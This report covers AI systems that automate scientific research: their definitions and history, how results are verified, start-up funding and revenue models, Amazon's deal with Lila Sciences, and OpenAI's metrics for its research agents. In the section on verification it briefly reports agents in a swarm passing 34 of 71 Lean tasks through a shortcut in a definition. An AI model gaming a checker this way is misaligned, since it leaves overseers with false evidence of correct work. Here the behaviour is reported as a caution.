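# Corporate investment in AI systems for autonomous scientific discovery

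## What is an autonomous research system?

An autonomous research system is an AI system that carries out several linked steps of research, including choosing the next test, without a person directing each step. Start-ups and large AI companies are paying to build such systems for mathematics and machine learning, where all the work can be done on a computer, and for chemistry, materials science and biology, which usually require laboratory work. The goal predates the current investment by decades. In the 2000s, a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales generated hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them.

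### The research cycle

Research usually starts with a question. A researcher proposes a hypothesis that might answer it, designs and runs a test, analyses the data and writes up the result, which tends to raise another question. Researchers often return to earlier steps along the way. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) splits the process into eight stages, from having the idea to making the slides, and notes that a reviewer's criticism late in the process can send researchers back for more experiments.

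A system can skip some of these steps and still count as autonomous, but it has to link the analysis of one test to the choice of the next. Ross King, who built the yeast robot, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that any break in the loop turns the system back into a tool. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, falls outside the definition because people give it the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and it never decides what to test. A system doesn't have to write up its results to qualify, and writing a fluent paper without testing anything isn't enough.

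*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It includes any language-model system that completes a single stage of research, even if it only generates ideas, provided that the system and not a person picks the next action within that stage. The stricter test seems more useful for judging what a company has built, because plenty of scientific software predicts or summarises, but much less of it picks its own experiments.

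### From law-finding programs to language models

Programs of the 1980s automated one part of the research cycle, finding a law in data. The most famous, BACON, recovered the form of well-known scientific laws by searching tables of measurements for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. People had already chosen what to measure. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) point out in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that BACON and similar programs relied on data that an experimenter entered or on simulated experiments.

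Adam, the Aberystwyth robot, ran the full research cycle, from forming hypotheses to testing them and analyzing the results. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes (proteins that drive chemical reactions) but not which genes code for them. Adam's software looked up genes that code for the same enzymes in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated each match as a hypothesis. The robot tested a hypothesis by growing a yeast strain that lacked the gene, with and without a nutrient expected to affect its growth, alongside normal yeast under the same conditions. Instruments measured the cloudiness of the liquid to estimate growth, and a statistical analysis then confirmed or rejected the hypothesis. In work on one group of enzymes, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the software chose experiments to keep down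 the total cost of identifying all the genes.

Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Biologists verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. In one case that went wrong, Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C codes for the enzyme glutaminase, and growth tests supported the prediction. But the gene also codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam could not consider this explanation because its model of yeast did not represent that kind of regulation.

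People had fixed that model in advance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a paper from Purdue University, lists the laboratory tests, the search space and the hardware as fixed too. Once the robot was running, its builders needed to supply only yeast strains and consumables. Adam's successor, Eve, which King's group reported in 2015, applied the approach to drug discovery and identified an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. People had also set Eve's screening tests and targets.

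Systems built since 2024 mostly use a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in place of the hand-built model of one organism. A language model on its own only takes in and returns text. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model outputs an instruction, such as to run a program or search for a paper, then the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. This software, called the scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools, a memory and often a fixed sequence of steps. The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that goes from idea to finished paper, at first relied heavily on its scaffold, including a human-written template for each experiment. The 2025 version removed the need for these templates.

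It is unclear how much scaffolding a good model needs. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent part of 2026 building several generations of research tools, directing the work and checking each result themselves, and got nothing they thought worth judging. Then they gave ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, a folder of papers and an instruction to keep going, and had results within a day. They concluded that their structure had mostly been a hindrance. But the models also improved over those months, so it is hard to say how much the simpler set-up helped.

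### Where the tests take place

Autonomous research systems differ most in what they can do without human help between one hypothesis and the next, which depends on where each hypothesis is tested.

Some autonomous research systems work only on a computer. The AI Scientist does machine learning research, so its experiments are programs that it can write, run and analyse without laboratory work. Mathematical research can also be done this way.

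Other systems propose hypotheses for people to test in the laboratory. In Google's Co-Scientist, several agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, and people then test the promising ones. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the experimental data and revises its hypotheses. A system that only proposes hypotheses is hard to call autonomous under the definition above, however good its hypotheses are. Robin has a stronger claim, though it still needs people to do the experiments.

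A third group directs robots in self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm or AI model chooses the experiments and the robots run them. One mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days and achieved a sixfold improvement in a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to speed up a reaction. Such a laboratory can find a better recipe without any hypothesis about why it works, and King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that also try to explain. He also points out that a wrong command to a machine is more serious than a false sentence, because it can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

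### How the check sets the pace

Every cycle needs a check that decides whether a candidate result holds. When checks are fast and inexpensive, a system can generate thousands of candidates and discard nearly all of them. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) attribute progress in mathematics and program search to checks that cost almost nothing and are often instant, which have allowed generate-and-score methods to improve bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. This difference probably affects how fast a field can be automated more than the quality of the ideas does.

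The quickest route to near-certainty is a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of checked mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one of the independent checks, which compiled all 175,187 files, passed them through Lean's kernel, the program that does the checking, and tested everything the theorems depend on with a second kernel that other programmers had written. A rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines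 later passed six kernels in five hours. These checks require computer time and some expert attention.

When Lean accepts a proof, it shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The statement may not express what the mathematician meant. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a formalisation in which Lean accepted a theorem that was true only because the class of objects it referred to contained nothing except the zero function; human reviewers caught the problem. They also cite a swarm, or large group of agents, in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

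An executable metric is a program that scores a candidate automatically, for example by timing an algorithm or measuring how well an equation predicts data held back from the search. Scoring uses computer time and is often immediate, although a candidate that is itself a machine-learning model may first need compute-intensive training. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which pair a language model with a scoring program, have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms this way. How conclusive a score is depends on the metric. Timing can settle whether a proposed sorting routine is faster, but Ding and colleagues warn that in science a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism.

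Laboratory experiments also require supplies, machines and time. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical one ran for four days because the yeast needed time to grow. Measurements are noisy, so each hypothesis needs repeated runs and a statistical test. Even a clean result can support the wrong explanation, as the YIL033C episode shows.

Clinical trials, which test a treatment on patients, are far slower and more expensive. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on trials for the lung disease COPD, gives a median cost of about $19 million for a pivotal trial, the kind that supports an application for approval; the middle half of trials cost between $12 million and $33 million. Phase 3 trials, the large late-stage ones, enrol about 630 patients on average and last 38 months. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs took about 10.5 years to go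 from the first trials in people to approval, in data from 2011 to 2020. Even then, the evidence is less conclusive than a proof. Researchers disagree about whether regulators should require two trials, which could nearly double development costs, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts one where a second would be infeasible or unethical.

A system can complete about ninety research cycles a year if each result takes four days, but only three in a decade if each takes 38 months. Running many experiments in parallel, as Adam did, makes each cycle more informative but no shorter. A company that automates drug research can therefore greatly speed up the search for candidates and still face most of the usual development time.

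### What people still supply

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy, which don't agree. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) uses three levels: tool, analyst and scientist. King's scale has six, running from an ordinary computational tool to a system that finds important problems for itself. Ding and colleagues also use six levels, and place The AI Scientist on the second highest because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places the same system at the middle of five levels, where the AI executes much of the work and people keep the authority to verify it. Both placements are defensible because the two scales measure different things. The labels are also unreliable. When a second person re-coded ten systems for Ding and colleagues using only abstracts, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time.

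A plainer method is to list what people still provide. Gusev and Bernal Neira look for five things:

- the problem
- the search space or dataset
- a score that a program can compute
- a stopping point
- corrections to the science along the way

The fewer of these a system needs, the more autonomous it is. Every earlier system in their comparison needed at least one.

| System | What people supplied | What checked the results |
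|---|---|---|
| Adam (2004–2009) | Model of yeast metabolism, growth tests, robots, search space | Automated growth tests, with human interpretation |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve (2024–2025) | Problem, program skeleton, scoring program | The scoring program |
| The AI Scientist, two versions (2024–2025) | Experiment templates or a topic; computing | A language model as reviewer; workshop reviewers |
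| Co-Scientist and Robin (2026) | Research goal | Laboratory experiments by people |
| A computational-physics pipeline (2026) | Field, curated knowledge, automatic review gates | Tests of numerical consistency |
| The Purdue swarms (2026) | Field or topic, rules of procedure, computing | Fresh agents; Lean for some claims; incomplete human review |

The two Purdue researchers say their runs needed only the first item, a scope that could be as wide as a whole field. This slightly understates their role, because they also decided when to stop each run and which of the agents' candidate topics should become papers, though they relied on the agents' recommendations. They gave no scientific corrections and had not finished checking the output when they released it.

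Autonomy does not guarantee that a system's results are correct or important. King notes that a system at his level 3, which is confined to a question and a set of experiments that people have defined, may make an important discovery, while one at level 5 may produce trivial or incorrect work. A closed loop does not guarantee good results either. Ding and colleagues found nine systems whose results fed back into the next step. In seven, the feedback came from an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer, and in an eighth the released material did not show how the loop worked. Only one, a materials-research platform from 2020 called CAMEO, used physical measurements to choose the next experiment, and it contained no language model. Their sample consists largely of computational research, where physical measurements are scarce, so the count is weak evidence about robotic laboratories.

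## Which start-ups are raising money to automate science, and how do they expect to earn it back?

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are the clearest examples of start-ups building autonomous research systems with laboratories of their own. Together they raised $850 million in 2025, and in 2026 they discussed raising about $2.5 billion more. Their backers expect the laboratories to produce experimental data that competitors cannot buy. It is much less clear how that data will earn enough to justify the prices investors are paying.

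### Who has raised what

Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in May 2025. According to Contrary Research, which analyses private companies, Periodic is automating a loop in which AI models read the literature, run simulations and pick promising materials. Robots then make them by mixing powders and heating them until they react, and the models learn from the measurements. The long-term goal is a material that carries electricity without resistance (a superconductor) at much higher temperatures than existing ones do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's $300 million seed round, the first stage of outside funding. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt among the other investors.

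Lila is older and works across a broader range of fields, covering drugs, chemicals and materials. Flagship Pioneering, a firm that creates biotechnology companies, started it in 2023. Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, a profile for investors, describes a model, Lila Iris, that proposes experiments, chooses the procedures, directs robotic instruments and uses the results to plan the next round, without a scientist's involvement each time. In *Join Our Mission*, Lila's chief executive, von Maltzahn (2025), announced $200 million of seed capital in March 2025. A $350 million Series A, the next stage of funding, followed that autumn in two instalments. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Lila on the Series A, names Braidwell and Collective Global as its co-leaders, while Sacra lists them only as new investors in the second instalment.

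Contrary Research considers Radical AI the closest match to Periodic. Radical AI also combines AI prediction with robotic laboratories, but its early work is on metal alloys for hypersonic flight. Edison Scientific, the commercial spin-out of FutureHouse, which developed Robin, sells AI agents for biology research. As with Robin, people still do the laboratory work.

Several other companies are often grouped with these four but fit the definition less well. Warp Sciences, co-founded by Kevin Weil, who used to run OpenAI's science unit, plans to make and test molecules for drug companies. Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026) describes a loop that starts with human chemists, whose experimental data trains the models. Warp would count as building an autonomous research system only once its models also choose the experiments.

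CuspAI and Orbital Industries use AI to look for new materials, which on its own is prediction. In May 2026, Kahn reported a $50 million round for Orbital (*Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*, 2026). Three weeks later, CuspAI was reportedly raising $400 million (Deutscher, *AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round*, 2026).

Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, is a borderline case but important because of its size. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn to advance drug pipeline* reported its latest funding in November 2026. Deciding which molecule to make is close to choosing an experiment, which is some reason to include the company. But Sacra describes its strategy as computational molecule design rather than general autonomous experimentation, and a system that leaves people to test the molecule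 and interpret the result automates only half of the research loop. Project Prometheus, which Bezos co-leads, is also hard to classify, because it disclosed little about whether its systems would run experiments. It started in November 2025 with a reported $6.2 billion to build AI for engineering and manufacturing.

| Company | Field | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
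| Periodic Labs | Solid materials | Seed, September 2025 | $300 million | $1.3 billion post-money | Andreessen Horowitz | Closed |
| Periodic Labs | | New round, March 2026 | $500 million | $7 billion | — | In talks; closing not confirmed |
| Lila Sciences | Biology, chemistry, materials | Seed, March 2025 | $200 million | — | Flagship Pioneering | Closed |
| Lila Sciences | | Series A, September–October 2025 | $350 million | Above $1.3 billion | Braidwell, Collective Global | Closed |
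| Lila Sciences | | Series B, June 2026 | About $2 billion | $8.5 billion pre-money | CalPERS, NVentures | In talks; still raising in December 2026 |
| Radical AI | Alloys and other materials | Seed, July 2025 | $55 million | — | RTX Ventures | Closed |
| Edison Scientific | Biology | Seed, December 2025 | $70 million | — | — | Closed |
| Warp Sciences | Drug chemistry | Series A, October 2026 | $215 million | $865 million post-money | Lightspeed | Closed |
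| Orbital Industries | Materials | Series B, May 2026 | $50 million | — | — | Closed |
| CuspAI | Materials | New round, June 2026 | $400 million | — | — | Reported as being raised |
| Project Prometheus | Engineering, manufacturing | Launch, November 2025 | $6.2 billion | — | Jeff Bezos, in part | Reported |
| Isomorphic Labs (borderline) | Drug design | November 2026 | $5 billion | — | — | Announced |

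Neither of the two big deals under discussion appears to have closed. Contrary Research found no confirmation of Periodic's by June 2026. An October profile of Fedus in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), mentions only the 2025 seed round, but it focuses on his career and ideas and might have left out a newer round. The evidence is clearer for Lila, because *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on December 2, 2026 that the company was still in talks, six months after they were first reported.

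Excluding Isomorphic and Project Prometheus, the closed rounds in the table total $1.24 billion, and the rounds under discussion total $2.9 billion. Most of their combined total is therefore money that no one is known to have paid. Including those two companies would add $11.2 billion, so estimates of investment in "AI for science" depend heavily on which companies are counted.

### What the Lila valuation implies

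Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Lila hoped to raise about $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $8.5 billion, which is what investors agree the company is worth before their cash arrives. Adding the cash gives a post-money valuation of about $10.5 billion, so the new investors would own about 19% of the company (2 ÷ 10.5). CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm, were to anchor the round.

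Coverage of Lila's previous round is inconsistent, so comparing it with this one takes some care. Bloomberg Law's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) put Lila's valuation at roughly $1.23 billion after the first instalment, but did not specify whether this was pre-money (excluding the new investment) or post-money. Axios called it pre-money. A month later Lila raised another $115 million, and its valuation rose above $1.3 billion. If the $1.23 billion already included the first $235 million, adding $115 million gives about $1.35 billion, which fits the reported figure. If it did not, Lila would have been worth almost $1.6 billion after the full round. The $1.3 billion is therefore probably a post-money figure.

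On that reading, Lila's post-money valuation would rise about eightfold in eight months, but $2 billion of the increase would be the new cash. For someone who invested in 2025, the relevant increase is from the old post-money valuation of $1.3 billion to the new pre-money valuation of $8.5 billion, or about 6.5-fold. Periodic's talks implied a similar jump. Its seed round added $300 million to a reported $1 billion pre-money valuation, and Contrary Research calculates that a new round at $7 billion would be roughly a fivefold increase in about six months. If that $7 billion excluded the new money, the company would be worth $7.5 billion after the round.

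Stock-market investors value related companies much more cautiously. Contrary Research points to Recursion, which uses automated laboratories to look for drugs. In June 2026 its market value was $1.7 billion, about 26 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. Schrödinger, which sells software for simulating molecules, was worth $1.1 billion, about four times its revenue. A company worth $10.5 billion would need annual sales of about $400 million to match Recursion's ratio, or about $2.4 billion to match Schrödinger's. The comparison is loose because start-up investors are paying for growth they expect later, but it suggests that Lila's backers expect either a very large service business or a share in some valuable discoveries.

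### The case for owning a laboratory

In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, Anjney Midha (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz explained why the firm invested in Periodic. Midha argued that language models improved by training on more and more text, and that the best of them have now used up the internet. Existing text is also a poor guide to chemistry and physics. Published values for formation enthalpy, the energy change when atoms combine into a compound, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot reliably predict the next compound. Researchers rarely publish failed experiments, so models have almost no data on recipes that didn't work. A company that runs its own experiments can record both successes and failures.

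Experiments can also replace the human judgement used to train chatbots. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, then rewarded the model for producing the kind they preferred. Fedus argues that this teaches style and tone more than correctness. Periodic wants to reward its models according to experimental results instead. If a model predicts that a recipe will produce a certain crystal, robots follow the recipe and an instrument measures the product to check the prediction. These experiments would play roughly the same role in materials science as proof checkers do in mathematics, though they would be slower and their results noisier.

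In the podcast interview that 机器之心 summarises, Fedus said that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that a sentence in a paper such as "we synthesised this material" leaves out an enormous number of choices about how. He said AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures, and that materials science has nothing like that collection.

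Midha's firm led the round and profits if others agree with him, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also called leading models "terrible" at physics and chemistry in September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But the point about failed experiments doesn't depend on how good the models are, because even a better model can't use a result that nobody wrote down.

Some early evidence suggests that laboratory data helps. In September 2026 Periodic released Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns), further trained on data from Periodic's own laboratory. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at interpreting X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a material are arranged, on a benchmark that Periodic designed. This skill is useful in an automated laboratory, which has to identify what it has made. But it's a narrow task close to the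 training data, and the investors' argument depends on the data also helping with discovery.

### Slow experiments, expensive buildings and the distance to a product

How quickly a laboratory can collect useful data depends on the experiment, which is partly why Periodic chose powder synthesis. Çubuk compares the dexterity it requires to that of the coffee-making robots in airports, and Fedus says that materials research offers fairly quick cycles, tolerable noise and good existing simulators. SiliconANGLE notes that one materials experiment can produce several gigabytes of data, but that much data about one sample may teach a model little about the next thousand materials. The number of different things the robots can make and measure probably matters more than the volume of data.

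Failed experiments are also harder to use than the argument implies. A synthesis can fail because the compound is unstable, or because the furnace was too cool or a powder was impure. Only the first kind of failure is evidence about the compound. To tell them apart, a company has to record what the experiment was for and exactly how it went. Periodic has tried several ways of doing this, including asking its scientists to wear cameras, which they disliked. It now uses voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

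The more serious doubt is whether the data will give Periodic a lasting advantage. Contrary Research points out that each cycle adds to a dataset that rivals can't buy or copy from the web, but rivals can build laboratories and produce their own data. Powder synthesis appealed to Periodic because it was cheap and easy to automate, and it is just as cheap and easy for Radical AI. The advantage would last only if the first company's models improved so much faster that latecomers could not catch up, which depends on how far lessons from one material carry over to others. Periodic's founders acknowledge that they don't know how well learning about superconductors transfers to magnets, let alone to fluid mechanics. If it transfers badly, the company will need a separate dataset for each type of problem.

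Laboratories also cost money whether or not anyone uses them. Lila planned to open a 200,000-square-foot site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the third quarter of 2026, and it also has to pay to train its own models. Sacra expects Lila's profit margins to be well below those of a software company, and warns that Lila could carry heavy fixed costs for a long time if it adds laboratories faster than customers.

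A new material can also be a long way from a product people will buy. Before co-founding Periodic, Çubuk led GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023, about 380,000 of them stable. The project stopped at prediction, and Contrary Research says most predictions fail when someone tries to make the material. Even a material that can be made may be too expensive, too fragile or impossible to produce in bulk. After decades of research, for example, the best superconductor that works at normal pressure still has to be cooled to about 135 kelvin (−138 °C), and it belongs to a family of brittle ceramics that are difficult to turn into wire. An autonomous laboratory could find a better superconductor without solving any of the manufacturing problems.

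In medicine, the wait for returns is even longer. Axios, quoting the Financial Times, reported in September 2025 that regulators had not approved a single AI-discovered drug after more than a decade of investment, and that few had reached late-stage trials. Von Maltzahn responds that earlier companies searched existing research for treatments, while Lila will generate new evidence in its own laboratories. This may well lead to better drug candidates, but it will not shorten clinical trials.

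The data argument seems strongest for materials that robots can make in hours and customers can test soon afterwards. It is weaker for drugs, and weaker still for one system that covers every science, which Lila is trying to build.

### Ways to earn the money back

The most direct way to earn money is to sell access. Through its Catalyst service, Lila lets other companies' researchers use its models and robots for their own projects without having to build a laboratory. Lila gets paid whether or not the research succeeds, which makes the income fairly predictable. But it has to keep the machines busy, and it competes with firms such as Emerald Cloud Lab, which already lets customers run experiments remotely on more than 200 models of instrument.

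Periodic hopes to sell its models to companies with research departments. It would train a model further on a customer's simulations and experimental results so that the customer's engineers could analyse their data and plan tests faster. One early project helps a chip maker whose chips have trouble shedding heat. By March 2026 Periodic reportedly had several customers in the semiconductor industry and was earning revenue. It has not published prices or said whether it will charge per user, per project or by taking a share of discoveries. This business doesn't depend on finding a new superconductor, which is probably its main attraction to investors who can't wait decades.

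Warp plans to do contract research, an older business in which a drug company pays an outside laboratory to work on a problem and keeps the resulting molecule. Warp had about 20 employees and no disclosed customer when investors valued it at $865 million including their new investment, or $650 million without it. There is demand for this work because drug developers often need hundreds of variants of a molecule made and tested. However, a contractor usually earns the same fee whether the molecule becomes a best-selling drug or fails.

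Owning discoveries offers much larger rewards, and Lila partly attempts this through its other service, Creation, in which it runs a whole search for a client and delivers tested molecules or materials. Sacra thinks Lila probably charges fees and milestone payments, and in some cases takes a share of the patents or of a new company set up to develop the result. A patent owner can also license the invention to another firm, which pays to use it, funds the trials or the factory, and keeps most of the profit. A start-up that develops the product itself could keep more, but would need much more capital and several more years.

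| Way to earn | Example | When the money comes | Who usually owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory access | Lila's Catalyst | As customers use it | The customer |
| Models for research teams | Periodic | As customers use them | Depends on the contract |
| Contract research | Warp | As the work is done | The customer |
| Discovery campaigns | Lila's Creation | Fees, then milestones | Sometimes shared |
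| Licensing a patent | Possible for any of them | After a discovery, often years later | The start-up |

Ownership of data may matter more than ownership of molecules and materials, though it gets less attention. Sacra argues that each Lila customer's project yields results that improve Lila Iris, which then attracts more customers, whereas an ordinary contract laboratory learns little it can use on the next job. Warp makes a similar pitch. But customers have good reason to resist sharing their data. A drug company that pays for 500 failed molecules would not want those results to help a competitor avoid the same failures. Start-ups could offer a discount to customers who share their data, or run their own experiments. If most customers insist on secrecy, though, the start-ups will have much less of the exclusive data that investors are paying for.

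Fees for access and contract work can bring in money within months, but they look like the income of a capital-intensive service company. Lila's $10.5 billion valuation is hard to justify on those fees alone. It makes more sense if Lila's models become much better than anyone else's, or if the company keeps a stake in a few discoveries that turn into major products.

### Amazon Discovery Labs

Amazon announced the largest known customer deal of this kind on December 1, 2026. Amazon Discovery Labs pairs the company's own researchers with Lila's AI and robots, with a budget of up to $100 million. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push* (2026) lists the four problems they will start with:

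- cooling for data centres that uses less energy
- lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport
- coatings that let Amazon seal its packaging with heat
- tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers

Amazon will pay Lila Sciences up to $100 million to use its platform, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026). This is a customer contract, although some headlines call it an investment. Amazon is buying research and gets no shares, so the payment does not count toward Lila's funding. Some of the money will presumably return to Amazon, because Lila rents most of its computing from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

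Amazon's programme counts a material as a discovery only when it works in real use. A coolant, for example, would have to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. This is a much stricter test than predicting a stable crystal or even making one. Research often ends when a material passes a laboratory test, only for the material to prove too expensive, wear out quickly or be hard to mass-produce. However, Amazon will judge the results itself, and it has not said when it expects the first ones. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon investit 100 M$ dans les laboratoires autonomes* (2026) points out that the size of the budget does not indicate the quality of the science, and that the programme has yet to produce discoveries that others can reproduce and that make economic sense.

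The ownership terms favour Amazon, but the public description of them is ambiguous. According to Reuters, as Faisal relays it, Amazon will own the discoveries through a perpetual licence, though owning an invention is normally different from holding a licence to it. If Amazon owns the patents, Lila earns only a fee, and Amazon can stop everyone else, including Lila, from using a new coolant. If Lila owns them and Amazon has a permanent licence, Lila earns the fee and might also be able to sell the coolant to other data-centre operators, unless the licence is exclusive.

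AWS plans to let other companies use Lila's technology inside their AWS accounts from the second half of 2027, starting with drug, chemical, energy and materials companies. Le Monde Informatique notes that AWS will have to keep each customer's research data separate, since much of it concerns confidential materials and processes. Strict separation would make the service easier to sell, but it would limit how much Lila's models could learn from each customer's data unless the contracts allow shared training.

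The deal is valuable to Lila partly as a demonstration, because its platform will work on a demanding customer's real problems and a failure would be clear. But even if Amazon spent the full $100 million in one year, that would be less than 1% of the $10.5 billion valuation under discussion. To justify that valuation, Lila would need several customers of this size, or a valuable stake in those customers' discoveries.

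### Public money

Governments give these companies far less than investors do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, chose 12 "AI scientist" projects in January 2026 and offered about £500,000 for each. One is a Lila project on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that emit light of a precise colour. The grant is about a thousandth of what Lila has raised from investors, so it matters mostly as a sign of official interest.

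The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a much bigger effort. Through it, the Department of Energy aims to connect the national laboratories' data, supercomputers and robotic equipment with AI models. Periodic and Project Prometheus were among the companies that agreed to collaborate with the department that December, but these agreements don't provide them with funding. Radical AI has a development contract with the US Air Force for its hypersonic alloys, which is also public money but pays for specific work.

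## What are the large AI companies spending and building to automate research?

OpenAI and Anthropic are automating their own field first. An experiment in AI research is usually a program that changes how a model learns, runs the training and compares the scores, and the two companies already own or rent the computers to run it. Periodic and Lila, by contrast, need a laboratory before their systems can test anything. OpenAI and Anthropic can also use the result immediately, because a better training method makes the next model cheaper or more capable, and that model can help find the next improvement. A better superconductor would be worth a great deal of money, but it wouldn't speed up work on the next model in the same way.

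Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines it as AI helping to develop more capable AI systems, which can then contribute to further advances. AI's contribution could range from minor help to doing all the research on its own successor. Google DeepMind reported a mild early case in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the company's main language model, and cut the model's training time by 1%.

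A loop like this doesn't have to accelerate. Each improvement makes research faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, and experiments still have to wait for computers. Progress speeds up only if the faster research outweighs the harder ideas and the waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the evidence about whether it does, and some of that evidence became public in autumn 2026.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

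According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two targets in an October 2025 livestream: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first target and was making strong progress toward the second.

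OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including ones that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. An intern need not be an autonomous research system, because the definition doesn't require it to choose its own next test, though it might do so during a multi-day task. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would still work under human supervision, but it would advance deep learning (the technique behind today's models) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

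The most widely reported number in the announcement was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run, including agents launched by other agents, and converts the total into eight-hour days. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. A researcher who kept three agents busy all day would produce roughly that figure, whether or not the agents solved the problem they were working on.

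The number measures how much work researchers hand over to agents, but it is a poor guide to how much research the agents produce. It could even understate their output, since an agent may write in an hour what takes a person a day. It does show how fast habits changed, since total agent time was still below total human time before June 2026.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the output included much more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. Planning takes few words, so a word count probably understates its share of the work. Still, the small fraction is consistent with OpenAI's description of people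 choosing the direction.

Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from everyday work at OpenAI, where several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that they had much more computing power.

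### How often the agents succeed

Success rates are more relevant but harder to measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' sessions would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

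A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported on November 18 that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks with no human help in October, up from 23% in March. Within that average, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) made this contrast the headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

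The company's agents fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, yet its intern handles tasks of a few days. Both can be true, mostly because the intern works "under human direction". A researcher can step in and correct its work, whereas the November figure counts only unaided successes. The intern therefore needs a fair amount of supervision.

Supervision matters more as projects get longer. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, agents would finish it unaided only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). The odds are better in real projects because agents can notice failures and try again, but this compounding helps explain why people are still needed even when the success rate on short tasks doubles.

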